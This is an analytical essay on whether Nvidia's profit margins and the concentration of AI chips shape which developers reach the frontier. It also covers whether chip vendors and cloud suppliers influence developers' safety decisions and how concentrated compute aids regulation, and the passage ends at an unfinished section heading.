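Google is the closest test of whether Nvidia's margin slows training, since it mostly uses its own TPUs and doesn't pay that margin on them. If the margin were the main thing slowing training, Google DeepMind should have pulled well ahead of developers that depend on Nvidia.

Google had more computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's total. But Google DeepMind itself seems to have had no more than OpenAI, which was paying both Nvidia's and the cloud companies' profit margins.

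The main reason is that Google uses its chips for many other things. Epoch AI reports that, according to Google, about half of the company's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. That half includes some business use of Gemini. Google DeepMind shares the other half with products such as search and video recommendations.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Google began making TPUs a decade ago and had large search profits to pay for them, so its lead in capacity may owe little to chip prices. Google still pays Broadcom and depends on the same memory and packaging as Nvidia. A proper test would need the growth rate of Google DeepMind's capacity, which Epoch AI doesn't know. Comparing how much computing power Google and Microsoft get per dollar would also help, but Google doesn't publish its TPU spending.

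In a shortage, chips are expensive to use even for a company that acquired them cheaply. Every TPU that Google DeepMind keeps for training is one that Google can't rent to Anthropic, so the real cost to Google is the rent it gives up.

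## Does chip concentration favour the largest AI companies?

Nvidia's margin may have little effect on how many chips the world makes in 2026, but it could affect which companies use them to train frontier models. The largest companies have far more computing power than anyone else, mostly because they have larger budgets, and cheaper chips would leave the gap between budgets about as wide. Nvidia benefits from having many customers and has helped several new cloud companies grow, but much of those companies' capacity goes to developers that were already large.

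### Budgets, bargaining power and favouritism

Frontier training may be too expensive for more than a few companies, whoever sells the chips. Large buyers may also get more computing power for each dollar, and a vendor with scarce chips may favour some customers over others. Critics of Nvidia often treat these explanations as one, although each predicts different outcomes.

| Explanation | What we should see | If chips became cheap and plentiful |
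|---|---|---|
| Cost of frontier training | Few developers at the frontier, but a newcomer with enough money can join them | Still few developers, with larger models |
| Advantages of large buyers | Small developers pay more for the same computing power | The gap in prices narrows but does not close |
| The vendor's choices | Two developers with equal budgets get different access | The vendor loses most of its power to favour anyone |

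Budgets can matter more than price differences. If a large developer spends $40 billion a year on computing and a small one spends $1 billion but pays 30% more per unit, the large developer gets 52 times as much computing power. If both paid the same price, it would still get 40 times as much.

The 30% figure is an assumption. Nvidia's higher prices for networking equipment add only about 10% to a neocloud's capital costs, but a large developer can also save money by moving work to other vendors' chips. How vendors allocate chips could matter more than any of these price differences, because even a developer with $1 billion cannot buy chips from a vendor that has sold out.

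### Owning chips and using them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. Epoch AI starts with each vendor's estimated sales, then uses company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres to divide the chips among buyers.

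These figures don't show who trains models on the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity, so it counts towards the totals of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other cloud companies. Google owned far more chips than any other company, but it is unclear whether Google DeepMind had more computing power available than OpenAI. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI rented, but outside estimates suggest that about half of Meta's capacity in mid-2025 was used to select advertisements and posts for users.

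It is also hard to separate the owners of chips from their users. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, and Epoch AI leaves the chips that run this service out of OpenAI's total. Including them would raise the total by about 25%. OpenAI gets some of the revenue from the service but doesn't control the chips.

Chip ownership still matters, because the owner collects the rent and can choose a different customer when a contract ends. But the rise in the hyperscalers' share from 63% to 71% is weak evidence that Nvidia favours big companies, because their total includes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which Nvidia doesn't sell.

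### Would cheaper chips make room for more developers?

The best-known economic argument that frontier AI tends towards concentration comes from Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*. A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it, so its average cost falls as it gains customers:

average cost = training cost ÷ number of customers + cost of serving each customer

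Suppose training a model costs $10 billion and serving each customer costs $50. With 10 million customers, the average cost per customer is $1,050. With 100 million, it is $150, so the larger developer can make a profit at a price at which the smaller one would lose money. Economists call this an economy of scale. Developers also benefit from economies of scope, because one model can check code, edit text and answer health questions with only small changes. Researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of computing power, which adds to the larger developer's advantage.

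About half of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 went to serving users, and that cost grows with the number of customers, so the assumption that serving them is cheap now looks weaker. The other half went to research, which remains a very large fixed cost.

Korinek and Vipra expected a highly concentrated market in their first draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), written when OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. A popular ranking based on users' votes implied that people would prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time. In the finished paper, Korinek and Vipra still thought economies of scale could lead to concentration, but they described competition at the time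 as fierce.

More recent figures also show many suppliers. Akimitsu calculates a concentration index of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, with no provider above 19%. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to whichever model they choose. The data exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they probably understate the largest companies' share.

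Chip prices affect the training cost in Korinek and Vipra's argument, and a rough formula shows how this could change the number of developers:

number of developers = the market's yearly revenue after serving costs ÷ yearly fixed cost of each developer

Suppose developers together earn $100 billion a year after the cost of serving their models, and each must spend $20 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support five developers. Suppose also that the whole $20 billion is spent on computing, and that a fall in Nvidia's gross margin from 75% to 50% makes computing 30% cheaper, as in the earlier example. Each developer's cost then falls to $14 billion, and the market can support seven.

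That result depends on developers training the same models as before and keeping the savings. If each developer spends the savings on a larger model, the fixed cost returns to $20 billion and the market again has room for only five developers. The economist John Sutton described this pattern in other industries in 1991. He argued that where companies compete by spending more on quality, the cost of staying in a market rises with its size.

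AI developers have responded to cheaper computing by spending more on it, much as Sutton's argument predicts. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing power used in leading training runs grew about fourfold a year, while spending on it grew about threefold.

Chip prices therefore affect the number of companies at the frontier less than the number that can follow behind it. A developer that only wants to match last year's best model has a fixed target, so a 30% fall in the cost of computing cuts the cost of reaching it by 30%. Such developers can still put pressure on the leaders' prices.

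### Two newcomers that reached the frontier

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later users ranked its Grok-2 model among the top three. Korinek and Vipra conclude that the market was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts". xAI relied on Nvidia's chips, and by the end of 2025 its two main data centres in Memphis held the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s. If Nvidia had wanted to protect its established customers, xAI's chip orders would have been obvious ones to delay.

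xAI was hardly a typical newcomer, though. Musk could raise very large sums, and xAI also benefited from its close ties to X, the social network he had bought. Its entry shows that Nvidia would supply a new developer with a rich founder, and says little about one without.

In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. xAI was also planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so the deal doesn't mean it had given up. But its willingness to rent much of its large fleet to a competitor suggests that chips alone don't keep a developer at the frontier. Anthropic had customers waiting for its models, so the same machines may have been worth more to it than to xAI.

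Anthropic's deal gives an idea of the prices smaller bidders face. Anthropic may pay $15 billion a year, which would come to $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent if it were all for Colossus 1. The true rate is lower because the deal also includes part of Colossus 2. A company with fast-growing sales can outbid a small laboratory even if Nvidia treats both the same.

Anthropic, founded in 2021, grew mainly on chips from Amazon and Google. It reportedly spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025, yet OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had about 70% as much electrical capacity as OpenAI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's explanation is that Anthropic's spending rose towards the end of the year, so a full year's bill understates the capacity it had by December. The gap therefore may not mean that Amazon's and Google's chips were much cheaper than Nvidia's.

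Revenue then paid for much more computing. Anthropic's annualised sales rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its spending on computing was expected to rise from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next. This growth is good evidence that Nvidia can't decide alone who reaches the frontier. But Anthropic reduced its dependence on Nvidia with the help of Google and Amazon, two of the world's largest companies, which supplied chips, rented it data centres and bought shares in it. A developer without their support would have found it much harder to do the same.

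Size has since brought Anthropic better access to Nvidia as well. In its November results, reprinted by TechPowerUp, Nvidia announced that it had expanded Anthropic's access to its newest systems through cloud providers. It also said it was working with Anthropic to adapt future chips to Anthropic's models, which few small developers can expect a vendor to do for them.

### Smaller developers

Money and chips from Nvidia weren't enough to sustain Inflection AI. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from investors including Nvidia and Microsoft, and announced plans for a cluster of 22,000 H100s, which was very large at the time. Nine months later its co-founders and most of its staff left for Microsoft, which paid $650 million under a licensing deal. Korinek and Vipra describe similar deals between Amazon and Adept and between Google and Character.ai. Inflection's chatbot had never come close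 to ChatGPT's popularity, so the company's problem seems to have been finding enough customers to fund its next model.

Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023, has stayed independent, though Nvidia is also an investor in it. Mistral trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have the same 8-bit speed as H100s. By then OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, though that figure covers all its work rather than one model. In June 2025 Mistral announced plans for a larger cluster in France, starting with 18,000 Grace Blackwell chips. Those are equivalent to about 45,000 H100s, or less than 3% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

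Mistral's budget is enough to explain this gap. It raised €1.7 billion (about $2 billion) in September 2025, whereas OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Even if Nvidia had sold Mistral its chips at cost, Mistral would still have been far behind. There is no public sign that Nvidia has withheld chips that Mistral could afford.

These cases don't include companies that never started because they couldn't get chips or expected to wait too long for them. Such companies leave few records, so public evidence probably understates how much rationing harms newcomers.

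### Universities

University researchers are much further from the frontier. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in 2024, and about two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing clusters at three out of five or lower. Through careful engineering, the same group retrained Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, on four GPUs in 18 days, using about a third of the computing time its developers had needed. That run took 72 GPU-days, while the hypothetical trillion-weight model described earlier would take about a million.

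Public supercomputers narrow the gap but do not close it. Isambard-AI, a British machine that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. Training the hypothetical model would occupy the whole machine for over six months. Even if a fall in Nvidia's margin from 75% to 50% had let the government buy 1.43 times as many chips, training would still take more than four months.

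Lower prices would do more for ordinary academic work. A research group with a fixed grant could run 1.43 times as many experiments, which might matter a good deal to people who study how models work or how they fail. Because rents are rising, a grant agreed two years ago buys fewer hours today. High chip prices therefore limit university research, though lower prices would not bring universities to the frontier.

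### China and export controls

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Together they had about a million H100-equivalents, fewer than OpenAI was using, and China's share has been falling.

The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that smugglers brought over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024, though the number is very uncertain. Even if all of them were H100s, they would add only about a tenth to China's total. Rented capacity could add more, but Epoch AI has not yet estimated it.

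American export controls explain this small share much better than Nvidia's preferences do. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, and official exports paused only after the American government restricted the chip. By April 2026, after the rules changed, Nvidia was preparing to sell the more powerful H200 in China. It would not have done this if it were trying to keep chips from Chinese developers. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January 2027 still includes no revenue from data-centre computing in China.

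In addition to Washington's controls, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 in 2025, partly to help domestic chipmakers. The worldwide shortage has made losing Chinese sales less damaging to Nvidia, because other customers want the chips. This may weaken Nvidia's reasons to lobby for Chinese sales, but it is a consequence of the controls, not the cause of China's small share.

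Chinese developers have released many models despite having few chips. Akimitsu counts 164 frontier models in 2025, of which 79 were Chinese and 68 were from the United States. Chinese models also handled about two thirds of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. Release counts don't measure quality, and OpenRouter's users may care more about price than most users do. But the figures suggest that computing power limits who can take part less than it limits how far ahead a developer can get.

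### Has Nvidia created new developers or new landlords?

Nvidia has a good reason not to favour the largest companies, because several of them design competing chips. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave were among the first to get Vera Rubin systems. Hyperscalers took about a month to bring these systems into production, half as long as the previous generation took, according to Kerravala (2026) in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*.

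Sales figures give this argument some support. NVIDIA divides its data-centre customers into hyperscalers (public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies) and a second group of AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. Sales to the second group rose 195% in the year to October 2026, while sales to hyperscalers rose 71%. The table covers a longer period, using NVIDIA's current definitions and the October 2026 figures from secwatch.observer.

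| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers | Other buyers | Hyperscalers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | 48% |
| October 2024 | $15.6 billion | $15.1 billion | 51% |
| July 2025 | $24.2 billion | $16.9 billion | 59% |
| October 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 69% |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 57% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 55% |
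| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 56% |

The 195% increase is measured from an unusually weak quarter. Over two years, sales to hyperscalers grew 3.8-fold and sales to everyone else 3.1-fold. In the latest quarter, sales to hyperscalers grew 23%, compared with 18% for other buyers. Nvidia also changed how it divides buyers between the two groups in mid-2026, which reduced the sales to other buyers reported for October 2025 from $20.9 billion to $16.1 billion. So far, the shift towards smaller buyers in 2026 has undone most, but not all, of the hyperscalers' gains in 2025.

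Sales to neoclouds also show only who bought the chips, not who uses them. In the April 2026 quarter, Nvidia's sales to AI clouds more than tripled from a year earlier, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027*, while sales to the whole non-hyperscale group rose 74% on the definitions then in use. Much of the growth therefore came from companies that rent chips to others.

The largest customers of neoclouds are mostly large technology companies and AI developers. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and CoreWeave has since signed large contracts with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Nebius agreed in 2025 to supply Microsoft with at least $17.4 billion of capacity. When Nvidia sells to a neocloud instead of a hyperscaler, the same developer may end up using the chip.

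In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that investors had put over $400 billion of venture capital into AI in the first half of 2026 and that companies spent roughly 70% of such funding on computing (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). But if her total includes OpenAI's $110 billion round in February, that round alone makes up more than a quarter of it. Kress also pointed to nearly 20 young companies with annual sales above $1 billion, naming the coding-tool maker Cursor, the design company Figma and Together AI, which rents out computing power. These companies show that demand for Nvidia's chips is spreading, but none of the three she named is known mainly for training frontier models.

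Nvidia has backed some new developers directly. In October 2025 it led a $2 billion funding round for Reflection AI, an American start-up that plans to release open models. In March 2026 it invested in Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. The lab agreed to install at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. A gigawatt would provide about three million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

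If that cluster is built, it will be the best evidence that Nvidia's support can create a new competitor at the frontier. So far, its support has mainly produced new companies that rent out computing capacity. At Huang's figure of $60 billion per gigawatt, Thinking Machines or its cloud providers still have to find far more money than most start-ups ever raise.

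## Do chip vendors influence how developers handle safety?

A company that can help a developer such as Thinking Machines reach the frontier could also use that position to influence how the developer handles safety. Here, influence means that a developer tests, secures, delays or releases a model differently because of a supplier. No known public contract or filing shows a chip vendor making supply depend on a developer's safety practice. The publicly known conditions attached to suppliers' funding concern revenue and computing capacity. Long-term purchase commitments create some indirect pressure to keep releasing models, but they add little to the cost of a short delay.

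| Channel | How a supplier could use it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of sale or cloud use | Demand safety tests before supplying chips | General rules against misuse, but no known rule on testing frontier models |
| Investor rights | Vote on decisions or hold back money | Funding that depends on revenue and capacity, mostly without votes |
| Threats to supply | Cancel or delay capacity | One public warning, from Elon Musk |
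| Security features in hardware | Make a model harder to steal | A real effect on security, which developers asked for |
| Purchase commitments | Leave the developer with bills that only new revenue can pay | Very large commitments, but no release known to have resulted from them |

### Conditions of sale and use

Nvidia restricts how customers use its products when it has a commercial reason. Since 2017, its licence for the software that runs GeForce gaming cards has barred most use in data centres, which pushes buyers towards more expensive chips. Nvidia could impose a safety condition in the same way. Its CUDA licence warns that Nvidia has not certified the software for systems whose failure could endanger life, but this warning concerns reliability and legal liability, and doesn't oblige developers to test models for dangerous abilities.

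Cloud companies forbid hacking, fraud and other abuses in their terms of use. They could invoke those rules against a developer whose model attacked other people's computers, but the rules set no standard for testing a model before release.

The US Federal Trade Commission has seen more of these contracts than almost anyone else outside the companies. In January 2025 its staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using documents the agency had ordered the companies to provide. The cloud companies had obtained equity in the developers or a share of their revenue, rights to consult on some decisions, and access to sensitive technical information. The developers had promised to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The report's main findings include no case of a cloud company requiring a developer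 to meet a safety standard in order to get computing power. Because the staff were studying competition, this is only modest evidence that no such condition existed.

One supplier, Microsoft, is known to have weakened a safety procedure. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed important releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early form of GPT-4, without waiting for the board's review. Microsoft acknowledged this to the New York Times in 2024. However, Microsoft was acting as a distributor of the model and had not threatened to withhold computing power.

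The closest thing to a safety condition on supply came from Musk, whose company SpaceX rents Nvidia-based capacity to Anthropic. In May 2026 he wrote on X that he had met Anthropic's senior staff before agreeing to the deal, and that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the capacity if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. He did not explain how he would judge harm. SpaceX is also a competitor of Anthropic that rents out machines, not a chip vendor.

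After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either Anthropic or SpaceX can end SpaceX's supply of computing capacity to Anthropic on 90 days' notice, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic expects to be paying SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month by then, so suddenly losing the capacity would hurt it. There is no public sign that Anthropic has changed a model to please SpaceX, but a general right to cancel could give a supplier influence over much more than safety.

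### Investors with money but few votes

Anthropic's 2026 prospectus offers the most detailed public record of what suppliers ask for when they finance a developer. According to Zinner, Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more in financing if Anthropic reaches certain revenue targets and meets conditions in its computing contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) gives Google's figure as $30 billion. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a milestone for computing capacity. These suppliers were able to attach conditions to their financing, and the disclosed conditions reward growth.

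Suppliers have little formal power over Anthropic's decisions. Strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust of financially disinterested members can elect a majority of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Amazon has agreed to own no more than 12% of the company and Google no more than 14.99%, though each cap has exceptions. Nvidia's full $10 billion would have bought less than 3% at the $380 billion valuation of February 2026.

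Amazon would also damage its own investment if it stopped supplying Anthropic with chips. It values its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion, more than twice the $110.0 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend with it, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A threat to cut off supply would therefore be hard to believe. The stake gives Amazon a reason to want Anthropic to grow faster, but also to fear an accident that would destroy Anthropic's value.

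A safety condition could still exist out of public view. Rijo notes that Anthropic blacked out large parts of the published agreements, including Google's revenue targets. The rules allow a company to redact only terms that are not material to investors, and a supplier's right to stop deliveries over safety would probably be material. But the exhibits Rijo lists include financing agreements and a chip lease, not the main cloud contracts, where such a right is more likely to appear.

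Suppliers' filings fill few of these gaps. Cape Fear Advisors compared the prospectus with the 2026 filings of Anthropic's partners and counted 18 relationships, only four of which both sides disclosed by name. Nvidia did not name Anthropic in its 2026 filings.

### Security built into the chip

Chip vendors most clearly influence how developers protect a model's weights from theft. Since the H100, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have offered confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted until it is inside protected hardware. The chip first proves its identity by signing a report on its software with a secret key. The developer's server checks the report and, if the software is unaltered, sends the key that unlocks the weights. The company running the data centre can then operate the machine without being able to read the model.

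A developer renting machines from a competitor can't easily build this protection itself, so its security depends partly on what the vendor designs. Nvidia extended the feature to a whole rack with Vera Rubin, which matters because a frontier model is too large for one chip. But Nvidia makes the protection optional, and developers have pressed for it. In May 2024, OpenAI called for accelerators that would keep weights encrypted until they reached the chip. Because so many developers use Nvidia's chips, a single improvement or flaw can affect security across much of the industry.

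### Anthropic's criticism of chip sales to China

Anthropic's dispute with Nvidia was about government export policy, not how Anthropic tested or released a model, so it doesn't meet the narrow definition of influence. It does show how a vendor treated a developer that publicly opposed its commercial interests. A vendor willing to punish disagreement about exports might also punish safety decisions it doesn't like.

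Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for strong export controls on chips in a January 2025 essay. That April, Anthropic supported tighter limits and described smugglers hiding processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and shipping them with live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should focus on innovation instead of telling "tall tales". In June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI and accused him of believing that only Anthropic should build it, which Amodei called an "outrageous lie".

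Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, after the Trump administration had decided to allow sales of the H200 to China, Amodei told an interviewer in Davos that the policy was like "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He argued against chip sales again in a long essay that month. Nvidia still put part of the money into Anthropic's funding round on 12 February 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In May, Anthropic published a paper on competition with China that again called for tighter controls.

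Anthropic's position therefore didn't change, and Nvidia did not visibly retaliate. By November 2026 Nvidia was expanding Anthropic's access to its newest systems.

This is still only weak evidence about other developers. In late 2025 Anthropic ran mostly on Amazon's and Google's chips, so it had less to fear from Nvidia than almost any other leading developer. Suppose Nvidia did press its critics to keep quiet, and silenced nine in ten companies that depended on its chips but only one in ten that had other suppliers. Anthropic would then have had a 90% chance of speaking out, compared with 100% if there had been no pressure, so the fact that it spoke out hardly helps to show whether Nvidia applied any.

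Cases where a developer wanted to criticise Nvidia but decided not to would be more useful, but they leave no trace. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that is afraid to speak from one that agrees with Nvidia or has no opinion. Anthropic has since signed large contracts for Nvidia-based capacity, so its future statements will be a better test of Nvidia's influence than its past ones.

Anthropic's conflict with the American government, by contrast, has a long public record. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August,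 but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The government also tried to put pressure on Anthropic through its suppliers. The department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, initially announced that no company doing business with the military could also do business with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have included Amazon and Google, though the formal designation was narrower. A supplier could therefore be pressured to act against a developer over its safety limits, even if the supplier had no objection to them.

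### Do purchase commitments make it costlier to wait?

When Anthropic amended its prospectus on 10 November, it had committed to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the year to September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Much of the committed spending is take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes it even if the machines sit idle. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable. By the same count, OpenAI has signed contracts worth $730.4 billion, but it has disclosed few cancellation terms.

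It may seem obvious that such bills push a developer to release models sooner. But the company owes a fixed bill whether it releases a model or not, so what matters is how much the contract changes the cost of waiting:

cost of a delay = revenue lost − costs avoided

Suppose Anthropic holds back a model for three months and loses 10% of a quarter's revenue, or $1.7 billion. Based on figures in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If it could hand back the unused machines, it would save about $250 million, and the delay would cost $1.45 billion. Under a take-or-pay contract, it must pay for the machines anyway, so the delay costs the full $1.7 billion. The contract makes the delay about 17% more expensive, but most of the cost is lost sales.

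A pause in training is different because research uses most of the computing. Less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of the year went on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If research accounted for 70% of the $9.9 billion bill in the third quarter, stopping research for three months could save almost $7 billion for a developer with fully flexible contracts, but nothing for one with fixed contracts.

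Anthropic is somewhere in between. Short-term commitments accounted for $5.0 billion of its third-quarter costs, about half its computing bill (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The SpaceX capacity will cost about $37 billion a year at full delivery. That is slightly more than the average yearly minimum Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined, which Sean calculates at $34 billion. Anthropic could therefore shed a large part of its capacity within months. It could also move idle training chips to customers or to safety research.

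The pressure would grow if revenue stayed flat for years. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in about $288 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2030. With its $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments, it would have $420 billion. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of the commitments fall within that period, so Anthropic would be about $30 billion short before paying staff. It could fill some of the gap by cancelling SpaceX's capacity or raising more money. But it has committed to more than its current sales can support, and Kahn quotes its warning that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments.

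Google's financing ties a supplier's money directly to Anthropic's sales. Zinner reports that Google can defer funding if Anthropic misses its revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose both sales and access to a loan if it held back an important model. Anthropic has exceeded such targets before, and it had not drawn any of this money by the end of June.

### Releases that developers held back in 2026

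In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding security flaws. It gave access to selected organisations, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so that they could fix their software first. Nothing public suggests that these suppliers asked for the restriction. Safety may not have been the only reason, since a large model is expensive to serve when computing is scarce.

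OpenAI shelved its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model in September after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. OpenAI also had very large computing commitments, and they clearly didn't stop it from holding back a model, but it released a successor in November. Both cases are consistent with the calculation above, in which a short delay is affordable. Neither shows what a developer would do if it had to wait a year or more.

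*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic's original 2023 policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the necessary safeguards are not ready. Anthropic dropped this binding commitment in February 2026. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the commitment lasted while the company's value rose from $4 billion to $183 billion and ended when it reached $380 billion, but does not claim that the rise in value caused the change.

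Anthropic's own explanation was competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while rivals were racing ahead. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June the company suggested a slowdown might benefit the world if its peers agreed and someone could enforce it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic won't slow down alone. Fear of rivals would be enough to explain this even if Anthropic could cancel every computing contract, though a company about to sell shares would have little reason to cite its computing bills as a motive.

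Rijo reports that in early November Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. If Anthropic then held back a model for a long time despite its computing bills, that delay would be better evidence than any so far.

### Should vendors vet their customers' safety?

Some researchers want suppliers to have more influence over safety. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies identify customers who use very large amounts of computing power, much as banks must identify their clients, and report risky cases to the government. Heim and other colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which describes how cloud companies could keep records, verify what customers tell regulators and help enforce the rules.

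In a stronger version, suppliers would judge safety themselves. Before delivering, say, 50,000 accelerators, Nvidia or a cloud company would ask for the developer's security plan and the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and refuse to supply the chips if these were inadequate. Only a few suppliers would have to take part, and they could act before training began.

Chip vendors and cloud companies may not know enough to judge how well a developer handles safety. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which is often enough to recognise a large training run. It can't tell from this what the model will be able to do or whether the developer has tested it well. Nvidia sees even less once it has sold the chips, and confidential computing is designed to hide the workload from whoever runs the machines.

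Conflicts of interest are harder to fix. Google and Amazon would be judging a competitor in which they own shares. Nvidia would have a reason to be lenient when chips were plentiful. In a shortage it could more easily be strict, but it could also easily use vetting as an excuse to punish a customer for buying from AMD. Cloud companies have already objected to a reported attempt by Nvidia, unrelated to safety, to approve their customers.

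A vendor would also not be accountable to the public for its decisions. The public would have no say in how much risk was acceptable, and a developer turned away by mistake would have no obvious right of appeal. If vendors agreed on a common standard to stop rejected customers from going elsewhere, competition authorities might treat the agreement as an illegal boycott.

A more limited scheme would leave the judgement to independent evaluators. The vendor would check only that a developer had a valid certificate, and would publish the number of customers it refused. This would largely answer the objection about competence and leave less room for favouritism. Someone would still have to appoint the evaluators, set the standard and hear appeals, which governments normally do.

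## Does a concentrated chip market make AI easier to regulate?

A government can more easily set standards for frontier training, or keep chips out of certain countries, when only a few companies make the chips, because it can write rules for Nvidia and a handful of other designers instead of watching every data centre. But Nvidia has the money to fight such rules and has often had a strong reason to. It opposed several American chip controls in 2025 and mostly succeeded, then softened its position in November 2026 amid a smuggling scandal. Having more American chip designers would probably make oversight only slightly harder, because nearly all of them would depend on the same factories. It might also reduce any one company's influence over policy.

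### Why regulators look at chips

The standard argument comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues. Developers need data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make them easier to govern.

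Large amounts of computing power are detectable. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would draw about 140 megawatts, which an electricity company would almost certainly notice. Computing power is also excludable, because a seller can refuse to deliver a chip and two developers can't use the same chip at full speed at once. It is quantifiable too, since a regulator can count chips and estimate how many operations a training run used. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training the hypothetical trillion-weight model would take six times that many. Finally, very few firms make the chips and the equipment used to produce them.

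A government could use these properties to see who is training large models, steer computing power towards some uses and away from others, or enforce rules by cutting off violators. Sastry and colleagues also warn that these tools could invade privacy and concentrate power in whoever controls them, and recommend against regulating small-scale computing.

The argument is stronger for the largest training runs than for dangerous models in general. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A regulator watching only the biggest clusters would catch the first developer to reach a new ability but could miss later ones.

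### One rule, thousands of buyers

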